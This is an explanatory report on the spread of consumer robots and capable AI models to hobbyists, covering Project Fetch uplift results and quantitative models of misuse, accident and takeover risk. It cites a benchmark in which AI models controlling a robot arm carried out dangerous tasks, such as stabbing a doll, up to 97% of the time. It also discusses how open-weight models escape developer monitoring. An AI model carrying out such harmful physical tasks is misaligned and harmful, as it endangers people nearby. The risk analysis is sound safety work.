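# Capable AI and robots in hobbyists' hands: who can cause harm, and how much

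## What can a hobbyist now buy, build and run?

Consumer robots are machines with motors, sensors and a computer that people can buy for home use. For decades most were vacuum cleaners and toys, but in the past few years robot dogs and small walking humanoids have also gone on sale. Over the same period, people have become able to run strong AI models on their own computers and to give engineering work to AI agents, which are systems that use software or devices to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

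A hobbyist is a private person who buys, builds or modifies technology for their own purposes, outside a company, laboratory or army. Most hobbyists want to learn something or to play. But robots and AI models are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for harmful purposes as readily as for harmless ones. Diffusion (the spread of a capability from a few people to many) therefore gives more people the means to hurt someone, deliberately or by mistake. The number of hobbyists who could cause harm, and how serious that harm could be, depends first on what they can obtain. A working robot needs a body, a brain and someone who knows how to make the brain control the body, and these have not all become easier to obtain at the same rate.

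### The body

Reachy Mini, a desktop robot that ships as a kit, is at the low end. Pollen Robotics' *Reachy Mini*, the French maker's store page, lists a Lite version at $399, which needs a separate computer, and a Wireless version at $499 with a small computer and a battery on board. The Decoder's *Hugging Face warns that closed-source robots threaten user control* gave earlier prices of $299 and $449, so both versions now cost more. The robot stands 28 centimetres tall, weighs 1.5 kilograms and moves only its head, its body and a pair of antennas. It can point a camera at things and talk about them, but it cannot pick anything up. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, showed one on stage reading a to-do list and sending emails, and called this "utterly trivial now", but Geerling (2026), in *Testing Reachy Mini*, found the setup hard to reproduce.

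Legs cost more. Hugging Face, which owns Pollen Robotics and is best known for hosting AI models that anyone can download, released printable designs for a pair in May 2026. Its *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) puts the parts at about $2,500, depending on sourcing, shipping and taxes. The builder prints the structural pieces, buys the motors and electronics, and reprints whatever breaks. The robot has no upper body yet. The developers show the real robot standing under a learned controller, and their walking experiments are at an early stage.

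For roughly twice that money, a hobbyist can buy a complete factory-built humanoid. Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, lists its R1 Air at $4,900 and its R1 at $5,900, before tax and shipping. Both stand 123 centimetres tall and weigh 27 to 29 kilograms. Li and Woo reported for Reuters that the R1 launched at 39,900 yuan ($5,566), compared with 99,000 yuan for the heavier G1 in 2024. The G1 is still on sale, and Robotics Center's reseller catalogue, *Unitree*, lists it from $13,500 and the Go2 robot dog from $3,790. Prices could well fall further. SemiAnalysis, a hardware research firm, examined the G1's design and estimated that Unitree was making a 67% gross margin on it at $27,300. CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026) reported that in April Unitree released a robot with two arms on a fixed or mobile base instead of legs. Unitree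 has shown hands for it with two, three and five fingers.

The Beijing government's *Here Comes World's First Unitree Store* describes the Go2 avoiding obstacles by itself, shaking hands and turning somersaults, and the G1 dancing and boxing. These are mostly performances, and SemiAnalysis notes that Unitree's humanoids have had a reputation for inconsistent reliability and little use outside entertainment and research.

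The Norwegian-American company 1X designed Neo for housework. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, priced it at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. For a chore Neo doesn't know, the owner books what 1X calls an Expert. According to Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, this is a 1X employee who controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset and can see whatever it sees inside the house, and the company records the session for later training. After an early press test, the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern listed fetching a bottle of water from the fridge among the things Neo still needed a human's help to learn, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

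That was in late 2025. In January 2026 1X announced software that it says lets Neo turn new requests into actions by itself. In July it showed new hands with a sense of touch, though Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that they still lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require. It is unclear whether any paying customer has a Neo at home yet. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) promised first deliveries before the end of the year but gave priority to the company's own staff, who test the robots in their homes. Tesla has put off customer deliveries of its humanoid to late 2027, and *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) names the hands, durability and AI as the obstacles.

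The robots a hobbyist can buy today are much better at walking than at handling objects. A robot dog does roughly what a slow remote-controlled vehicle with a camera does, but over rougher ground. Humanoids mainly add height and entertainment value. Work that takes dexterity and judgement still tends to need a person, either in the room or controlling the robot remotely through a headset.

### The brain

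An AI model consists of parameters, billions of numbers that its developers set by training. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. With a closed model the developer keeps the parameters and serves the model over the internet, which means that the developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Nobody can do that to a copy on a stranger's hard disk. (Whether developers should publish such copies at all is a long-running dispute.)

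The copy is also quite good. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, worked out the largest model that a single gaming graphics card could run, which depends on the card's memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top card at the time, sold for under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes, or 29.8 in the binary units that Epoch uses. Overhead takes up about 2 of those, and the working memory that a model needs to handle some 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of text takes up 6.6. That leaves about 21 for the parameters, which take 0.54 bytes each after compression, so the card can run a model with up to around 40 billion parameters.

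Epoch then collected scores for the best open-weight models small enough to fit, fitted a trend line through them, fitted another through the best models of any kind, and measured the average distance in time between the two. The lag depended on the yardstick:

| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on a gaming card |
|---|---|
| Composite index of many tests | 6.3 months |
| Broad test of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 7.3 months |
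| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 7.4 months |
| Ranking by users' votes (LM Arena) | 12.4 months |

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The ranking by users' votes is arguably harder to tune for, and it shows the longest lag, so for everyday purposes a year is probably a better guess than six months. Long answers further limit the size of model a home user can run, because they take up memory. Epoch points out that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take 15 gigabytes of working memory instead of 6.6. By the same arithmetic, the ceiling then drops to about 25 billion parameters. An owner can run a larger model by compressing it more, which lowers its quality, or by keeping part of it off the card, which slows it down.

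Epoch AI has since measured how far the best open-weight models, whatever hardware they need, lag behind the best models in the world. On its Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks, the average lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months. The test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as matching an earlier leading model if it came out ahead in only 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Even six months may be too short, since open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, and the leading companies do not release everything they have. The gap is not obviously closing, as Epoch's figure for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

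Few hobbyists could run those models at home. The July 2025 release of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 already included a version with 235 billion parameters, about six times what the gaming card holds. A hobbyist who wants to be only four months behind the frontier has to rent a server, which involves a company again, or spend far more on hardware. Using a single gaming card means being six to twelve months behind, if the 2025 relationship still holds. Both lags are measured from the frontier, so they should not be added together.

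An AI model can carry out tasks as well as answer questions when it runs as an agent. A fairly simple program gives the model a goal, runs whatever command or code it produces, feeds back the result and repeats until the job is done. People run such programs on their own computers, with either a closed model over the internet or an open-weight model on their own graphics card. An agent can also control a robot that has a programming interface.

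Language models are poorly suited to deciding, many times a second, where a robot should put its foot. Robot-control models do this instead. They are neural networks that turn sensor readings, such as camera images and joint positions, into motor commands. Developers train them on recordings of people steering the robot through a task, or by trial and error in simulation. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open robotics project, lets people share recordings and trained control models, so a hobbyist can start from someone else's work. A shared model may still fail on the hobbyist's own robot, because real motors and floors differ from simulated ones. Hugging Face supplies tools that replay a real robot's logs in simulation to narrow that difference. We can infer little about robot control from Epoch's lags, which come mainly from tests that a model takes on a screen. A hobbyist's robot could be years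 behind the best even if their chatbot is only months behind.

Buyers can't always run their own software on a robot, either. Robots Asia's *Unitree R1* describes the standard R1 and R1 Air as closed to owners' own programming. If that is right, anyone who buys Unitree's cheapest walking humanoid has to use the software it came with. Unitree does sell a version for developers, but it lists no price on its page and asks buyers to contact the sales team.

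### Know-how

Hugging Face intends its robot legs for people who are comfortable with motor setup, wiring, calibration and safety procedures. It tells them to start with gentle motor settings and have a reliable power cutoff. Requirements like these have kept most people out of robotics, whatever the parts cost. AI agents may now be making it easier to get started, since they can write control code and interpret error messages. Anthropic's Project Fetch tested this idea by giving a robot dog to people with no robotics training. Manual work is harder to hand over to an agent, and a person still has to do jobs like seating the connectors properly.

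### How many people own one?

Nobody seems to count hobbyists' robots, so any estimate has to come from sales. Unitree (2026) reported in January that it built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025, not counting its wheeled models. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide that year, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) repeats his figure. Zhou said that only a number in the low thousands do any work and that customers bought most of the others for entertainment. That category includes robots that rental firms hire out to dance as well as robots people keep at home, so hobbyists might own as few as a tenth of the 20,000 or as many as half.

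That makes 2,000 to 10,000 humanoids. Another 3,000 desktop robots had shipped by January 2026, according to *Reachy Mini*, an anonymous and unverified web page. 1X's 10,000 bookings add almost nothing, because few if any of those robots have reached buyers and a booking requires only a $200 deposit, according to 1X's *NEO*. The total for the start of 2026 is therefore roughly 5,000 to 13,000 machines, excluding robot dogs, which are cheaper than most humanoids, and anything sold this year. Tens of thousands of private owners worldwide today looks more likely than hundreds of thousands, though this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The AI needed to control a robot is much more widely available than the robots themselves, because everyone with a recent gaming graphics card already owns the hardware to run it.

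### Misuse, accident and takeover

Harm can come from this equipment in three ways, and a growing number of owners affects each of them differently.

An owner who wants to cause harm needs a machine and enough skill to use it for that purpose. The more owners there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a motive. But the risk that matters is the marginal risk, the harm that the technology adds beyond what the same person could already do without it. For example, someone who wants to injure a neighbour can already do so without a humanoid robot.

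Robots can also hurt people without anyone intending it. The risk depends on how many hours they spend near people, and on how heavy and fast they are. A Reachy Mini can fall off a desk. Neo weighs 30 kilograms and, according to 1X, walks at 1.4 metres per second and runs at up to 6.2. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, Neo carries about 29 joules at a walk and about 580 at a full run, twenty times as much. Accidents also include an AI agent misreading an instruction and driving a robot into somebody, and the failure of a home-built robot's experimental controller.

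In a takeover, an outsider breaks into someone else's robot, and the owner may well be the victim. The attacker does not have to buy a robot or know how to build one. 1X advertises that owners can pilot Neo from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset, and Unitree updates the R1's software remotely. An intruder who gets into one of these channels could pilot the robot or change its software. Ownership figures therefore show how many targets there are but are a poor guide to the number of attackers. If every unit of a model has the same flaw, one person could reach thousands of machines at once.

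## How much does AI help a person with no robotics training?

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is the most direct test so far of whether AI can supply the know-how that beginners in robotics lack. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while the other had only the internet. Anthropic wanted to measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than with the other resources they already have.

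### A day with a robot dog

The dog was a Unitree Go2, which anyone can buy. The teams first steered it with the maker's handset to get a feel for it. Next, without the handset, they had to connect their own laptops to the dog, read data from its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for driving it to the ball and back. Finally, the dog had to find the ball and bring it back with nobody steering.

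The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks Anthropic counted, only one more than the team without it. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its clearest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some of the online information about them is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunchtime. The organisers eventually gave them a hint, but one member kept working on the lidar until near the end of the day.

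Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude came close. Its dog could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around, but couldn't bring it back. The other team never had a working ball detector.

Claude didn't speed up every task. Once the unaided team had a video feed, it wrote its control program faster than the other team, though its operator had to steer by occasional still images instead of live video. It was also quicker at working out where the dog was relative to its earlier positions. The team with Claude had nearly solved that problem in the same time, but its map came out flipped. The team then tried a completely different approach, which failed, before returning to fix the original. Over the day, the team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code as the unaided team, some of it for side projects. People on both teams suspected that the unaided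 team would do better in a quiz on the software.

The eight participants worked as two teams, so for most purposes this is a sample of two. One bad decision about how to connect probably explains a good deal of the difference in time, and another group of four might not have made it. The hint helped the unaided team, which made the gap look smaller. But that team's members used Claude every day and had just lost it, and Anthropic expects the gap would be narrower among people less familiar with AI. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The result is decent evidence that AI helps beginners get past a confusing interface, but it is not a reliable measure of how much faster they get.

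### The same job without the team

Before that experiment, Anthropic had tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the job alone. It couldn't, because it got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, the follow-up published in June, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7. They ran three trials and left out the parts that needed a person's hands on a controller. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the opening prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task.

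| | Four tasks that both teams completed | Five tasks, including ball detection | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not finish all five | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was therefore about 38 times as fast as the unaided team and 19 times as fast as the team with the older model. These ratios partly reflect the time people need to read, talk and type, and the difference between ten minutes and six hours matters little to a hobbyist with a free weekend. It is more important that the model got connected in every trial, when its predecessor had failed at that step and four capable engineers had needed a hint. Much of its code worked at the first attempt. It picked an outdated method for detecting the ball but found a way to make it work.

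The test conditions made the work easier for the model. Researchers who had already watched two teams struggle through the tasks chose them and set their order, whereas a beginner at home would have to work out the steps or ask the agent to. The robot was a finished commercial product that could already walk, and nobody had to choose a motor or repair a joint. A researcher stood by the whole time, and although approving commands took no robotics knowledge, whoever did it could have refused a bad one.

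Opus 4.7 failed at the same point as the team with Claude. It could line the robot dog up behind the ball to knock it towards home, but it controlled the push poorly and the ball never got there. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the dog to fetch, so the hardware was capable of the task.

### Why the ball is the hard part

A model can connect a sensor by trial and error, because a failed command returns an error message and changes nothing in the room. Retrieving a rolling ball is harder because every push changes the ball's motion. The robot dog has to detect that the ball has gone off course, relate the error to the last push, and correct the next one before the ball rolls away. People using a handset learned to do this after some practice.

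Language models are too slow to keep correcting a robot dog's movements as it pushes a ball, the way a person does. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that driving a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while a model answering without any reasoning manages 0.2 to 0.4. That is one answer every 2.5 to 5 seconds, and a dog walking at one metre per second covers 2.5 to 5 metres in that time. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also has to pause for seconds at a time between movements. A model can instead write a program that makes the corrections, but then it has to decide in advance how hard the dog should push and predict how the ball will respond, which people learn by pushing the ball.

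Language models also struggle to control robots when speed doesn't matter. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models were thinking, and still no model got a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid up from the floor. When models directed a simulated arm movement by movement in kitchen tasks, the best succeeded 5.5% of the time. Models did much better when a pretrained robot-control model handled the robot's movements and they only gave it commands like "walk forward". Such controllers are widely available for commercial robot dogs, so someone who buys a finished robot doesn't need a language model to control individual movements, which is what it does worst.

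That was in July, and models have since improved a lot. In November, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which had language models control a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 61 successes in 100 test episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

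Success in these simulated tests varied sharply by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model walked the robot to its goal every time. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

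On real robots, models again fail at tasks that need precision. In September, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Two months later, the robotics company XDOF tested the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, 30 times each. The success rate had risen from 19.6% to 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), and the new model could tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in this test.

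It is hard to say how long precision will remain a barrier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a firm that ranks robot-control systems, found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds of success over the next three months. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model still finishes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees. Playground projects that this success rate will rise to nine in ten in a year if the pace since September holds, or to about a quarter if progress falls back to the two-year trend. Three months is a very short period from which to project a trend, so it would be unwise to base a plan on either figure.

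### Trials with more people

Only the first of these robot tests measured people, and it had just two teams. Nobody appears to have run a large randomised trial of AI help in robotics. Studies of AI guidance in other manual work also tend to be small. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) had eight participants assemble parts, and *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) had twelve follow recipes and apply a tourniquet. In both studies, the same people repeated the work with and without help, so the results mix the effect of practice with the effect of the guidance.

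Biology has a much better trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, without human guidance. Their tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

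Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few people finishing, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

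The result surprised experts and practised forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish, compared with 12% of the other group. The models were already outscoring specialists on written biology tests, and in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices only on a screen, AI made them about four times as accurate. In the laboratory, however, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one.

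The robot team seemed to gain much more than the trial's participants, probably because the work was different. Better AI can't explain the gap, since the trial took place in the same summer as the first Project Fetch, with models of the same generation. Most of the robot team's difficulties were on a laptop, where Claude could write the code and everyone could see within seconds whether it ran. A laboratory worker has to do the procedure by hand and may wait days to learn that it failed. Programming a finished robot is therefore more like the on-screen tests, while building one from parts is more like the laboratory work. Even for builders the trial is a rough guide, since the participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a workplace, as a hobbyist would.

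The trial is also out of date. In reflections published by METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, one of the trial's organisers calls it a snapshot of mid-2025 and notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. For instance, four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a photo. An agent with access to the robot's camera doesn't need the user to upload photos, but it still can't do manual work such as tightening screws.

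### What a beginner still needs

AI now handles most of the first three requirements below for a person who owns a finished robot with a programming interface. It helps much less with the others.

| Requirement | What AI now contributes | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writes working control and vision programs in minutes | Say what the robot should do |
| Integration | Finds a way to read the robot's sensors and send it commands | Plug in the cable |
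| Debugging | Reads error messages and tries again | Notice faults that show up only in the room |
| Money | Nothing, and the model's fees come on top | Pay for the robot |
| Parts and assembly | Advice | Get the parts, wire them and fit them together |
| Physical testing | Simulations and a view through the camera | Clear the space, stay near the power switch, repair damage |
| Fine control | Slow, simple handling, with frequent failures at precise work | Steer by hand or choose an easier task |

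An owner who leaves the programming to an agent may understand very little about the robot, because they skip the weeks of watching it go wrong that learning to program one used to involve. A beginner who approves an agent's commands without being able to read them isn't checking much. Even the engineers in Project Fetch made mistakes in what they asked for, which their programs then carried out. The team with Claude told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the dog and switch it off. The same team trained its detector to look for green balls, then found that it had trouble on the green artificial grass.

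With AI, someone who means harm no longer has to learn robotics or recruit a person who knows it. A human accomplice might refuse or call the police. An AI agent may also refuse, but this is a weak safeguard at present. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports on a safety benchmark in which leading models controlling a robot arm carried out dangerous tasks up to 97% of the time, though a model might behave differently with a person than with a doll. If the model is open-weight, there is also no company to cut the user off. Epoch AI put the lag between leading models and those that run on a gaming card at six to twelve months. If that still holds, a model on a home computer could match Opus 4.7's skill at connecting and programming a robot dog by about the middle of 2027.

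## How does a larger number of capable people change the risk?

Cheaper robots and better AI agents add to the number of people who could use a robot to hurt someone. Few of them will want to, and some of those will fail. The simplest estimate of what remains multiplies three numbers:

expected attacks per year = N × p × s

N is the number of people capable of an attack, p is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Professional risk models have more terms. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attempt works, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They run this calculation for attackers with and without AI and compare the results.

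### A worked example

Nobody seems to have measured how often capable people attempt attacks with robots or how often they succeed, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose that one capable person in 100,000 attempts an attack in a given year and that one attempt in ten succeeds. On average, 10,000 capable people would then carry out one successful attack a century, and 10 million would carry out ten a year.

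The 10 million would probably be less skilled on average than the 10,000, since people who take up a difficult hobby early tend to be good at it. If s falls to 0.01, the expected number of attacks drops to one a year. Some years would have several and others none. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%.

Many of these attackers would have done harm another way. If nine in ten would have used a knife or a car instead, the technology adds only 0.1 attacks a year.

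| Illustrative case (p = 1 in 100,000) | Capable people | Chance of success | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people, skilled | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Many people, equally skilled | 10 million | 0.1 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Many people, less skilled | 10 million | 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| The same, counting only attacks that would not have happened otherwise | 10 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |

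Applying the lower success rate to everyone simplifies the calculation. A stricter method calculates each group's contribution separately and adds them. The skilled 10,000 still contribute 0.01, and everyone else contributes about 1. Adding newcomers doesn't reduce the total, however low their success rate is.

N should include everyone who could afford a robot and get it to do what they want, because an attacker can buy one for the purpose. Counting only current private owners, who probably number in the tens of thousands, would put the world near the top row of the table. AI agents have removed much of the programming needed to control a robot, so N may already be much larger than the number of owners and could grow faster than sales do.

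The value of p is far less certain, partly because it depends on the kind of attack. The United States records several homicides per 100,000 people a year, so one in 100,000 is not implausibly high for violence in general. Terrorism is much rarer. Becker (2014), in *Explaining Lone Wolf Target Selection in the United States*, analysed 84 attacks by lone terrorists between 1940 and 2012. That is a little over one a year, while the population grew from about 130 million to more than 310 million, or roughly one attack a year per 200 million people. The count leaves out people who wanted to attack but never did, so it understates intent. If p is one in 200 million and the other figures are as in the third row, the expected number of attacks falls from one a year to one every 2,000 years.

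Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a similar calculation for a lone attacker who starts an epidemic. He estimated that 89,000 people could currently engineer a suitable virus, and his other figures imply that roughly one in 12 million of them tries in a given year. He estimated that if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the number of capable people would rise elevenfold to 981,000, but the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The chance rises less than the number of people because he assumes that biologists with doctorates are several times as likely to try as the less specialised people who join them. Newcomers can therefore differ in p as well as in s. He also doubles the newcomers' p in the scenario with AI, so he treats intent as depending partly on how easy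 the attack is.

Righetti's 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 12.75%, and the six subject experts and five top forecasters who reviewed his work were about as uncertain. A similar calculation for robots would be at least as rough. It would be more useful for comparisons than for predictions, because whatever the value of p, if it stays the same, a thousand times as many capable people would make a thousand times as many attempts.

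### Accidents need no motive

The sum for accidents looks much the same but has no term for intent:

expected injuries per year = machines × hours of use per machine × injuries per hour

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each robot runs for 100 hours a year and injures somebody once in a million hours. Then 10,000 robots cause one injury a year, and 10 million cause 1,000. In the table, 10 million capable people produced between 0.1 and 10 attacks a year. Accidents far outnumber attacks in these examples because every owner who uses a robot contributes to the accidents, while only one capable person in 100,000 contributes to the attacks. The number of accidents also depends on how much owners use their robots, whereas an attacker may need one for only an hour.

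The remedies also differ. Policing and the threat of punishment lower p, but they do little to prevent accidents, such as a robot falling down the stairs. A lower top speed or a better power switch reduces accidents directly. Aviation shows that engineers can make serious failures very rare. Murray and colleagues note that US regulators require failures serious enough to prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. At a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, 10 million home robots each running 100 hours a year would have about one such failure a year in total.

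Accident rates are also easier to estimate than attack rates. If there are 1,000 injuries a year, one year of honest reporting gives the rate to within a few per cent. If there are 0.1 attacks a year on average, the chance of a decade without one is more than one in three, so such a decade would hardly show whether the true rate was 0.1 or zero.

Estimating the risk of takeovers requires both calculations, because someone has to want to break in, and the harm that person can do grows with the number of machines in use.

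### Which technologies reach attackers

In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that the technologies that give violent groups and individuals more power are usually not the most advanced ones. According to Matthew Ormsbee's review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the traits she considers important are that the technology is accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and no longer cutting-edge. Ordinary customers want most of these traits too. This fits the Lionel Gelber Prize's note on the shortlisted book, which describes the danger as a predictable result of market forces.

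Cronin's main historical cases are dynamite and the AK-47 rifle. Construction firms used dynamite for demolition, but anarchists and other political groups soon used it to attack people, and the wave of terrorism that followed included bombings in 52 countries. The AK-47 was light and had interchangeable parts, and people with no military training could learn to use it, so it suited insurgents and criminals as well as conscripts. Cronin thinks that drones, smartphones, social media and 3D printing could follow the same course.

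Ormsbee objects that dynamite and assault rifles were lethal from the beginning and that it is a big leap from them to consumer gadgets. This is a good objection for robots, because dynamite contains the energy that does the damage, whereas a 27-kilogram walking robot contains motors, a battery and a camera. Cronin's list is probably more useful for predicting which technologies attackers will get hold of than how much harm they will do with them. Today's humanoids don't fit the list particularly well, since they are hard to hide and still unreliable, but an open-weight model on a home computer fits it better.

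### Who gets a capability, and when

Falling costs help both newcomers and people who already have a capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines this in the training of AI models. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As chips and algorithms improve, more people can afford to reach any given level of performance, which is called the access effect. The same money also buys more performance than before, so those who already had a capability can go beyond it, which is called the performance effect.

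In the formula, the access effect raises N. The performance effect raises both s and the damage that people who were already capable can do. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a similar distinction in biology, where general language models may help a wider range of people, while specialised design tools may extend what experts can achieve.

Pilz and colleagues describe how a hypothetical AI capability spreads. The biggest investors reach it first, smaller companies later and individuals last. By then the biggest investors have moved further ahead, and they may be able to use their stronger models to defend everyone against the weaker ones. Defenders have to prepare in the time before a capability becomes widely available, which is called the adaptation buffer.

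But a lead helps only while extra performance is still useful. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model makes little practical difference, so latecomers catch up with the leaders. Many simple harms probably have a low ceiling. A robot that only has to cross a room and knock someone over gains little from a better model once it can do so reliably. For harms like this, society can't count on defenders having better technology than attackers.

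Hobbyists can download a model that someone else has paid to train, so they don't have to wait for training to become cheap. Pilz and colleagues treat such releases as a separate way for capabilities to spread. Even without them, access would widen quickly. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) extrapolated from one estimate of falling costs that by 2029, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. He points out that laws that target large training runs would miss such models.

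### How few attackers it takes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make from everyday materials. Only a small fraction of people would want to destroy a city, whether out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, but among billions of people that would still mean a large number of bombers. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if it did them great harm.

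This is the extreme case of the N × p argument. If the American rate of lone terrorist attacks applied to the whole world, there would be about 40 a year. Hardly any of those attackers would want to destroy a city, let alone civilisation, but Bostrom's argument holds if even a few would.

He worries about technology that makes moderate harm extremely easy, so that it happens very often, and technology that makes extreme harm moderately easy, so that one success is enough. He illustrates the difference with a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If such teams could each make only a single crude nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. The size, skill and number of the teams are the same in both cases, and only the damage per success differs.

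Home robots are a long way from either kind. Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Even the harm he calls "moderate" is the loss of a city. His point about rare motives still applies to robots, though his conclusion about civilisation doesn't. He leaves open whether any technology will ever make the world vulnerable in this way, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none will. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to scenarios like easy nuclear weapons, and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent them.

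### Whether defenders keep up

So far the sum has treated s as fixed, but in practice defenders respond. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) examines how the chances of an attack change when both sides put in more resources. In several of its models, the extra resources help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of software flaws shows why. Suppose a system has ten hidden flaws, an attacker and a defender each find x of them at random, and the defender fixes the ones it finds. On average, the attacker is left with x × (10 − x) / 10 usable flaws. If each side finds one, that is 0.9, because they are unlikely to have found the same one. It rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten, because the defender has fixed more of the flaws the attacker finds.

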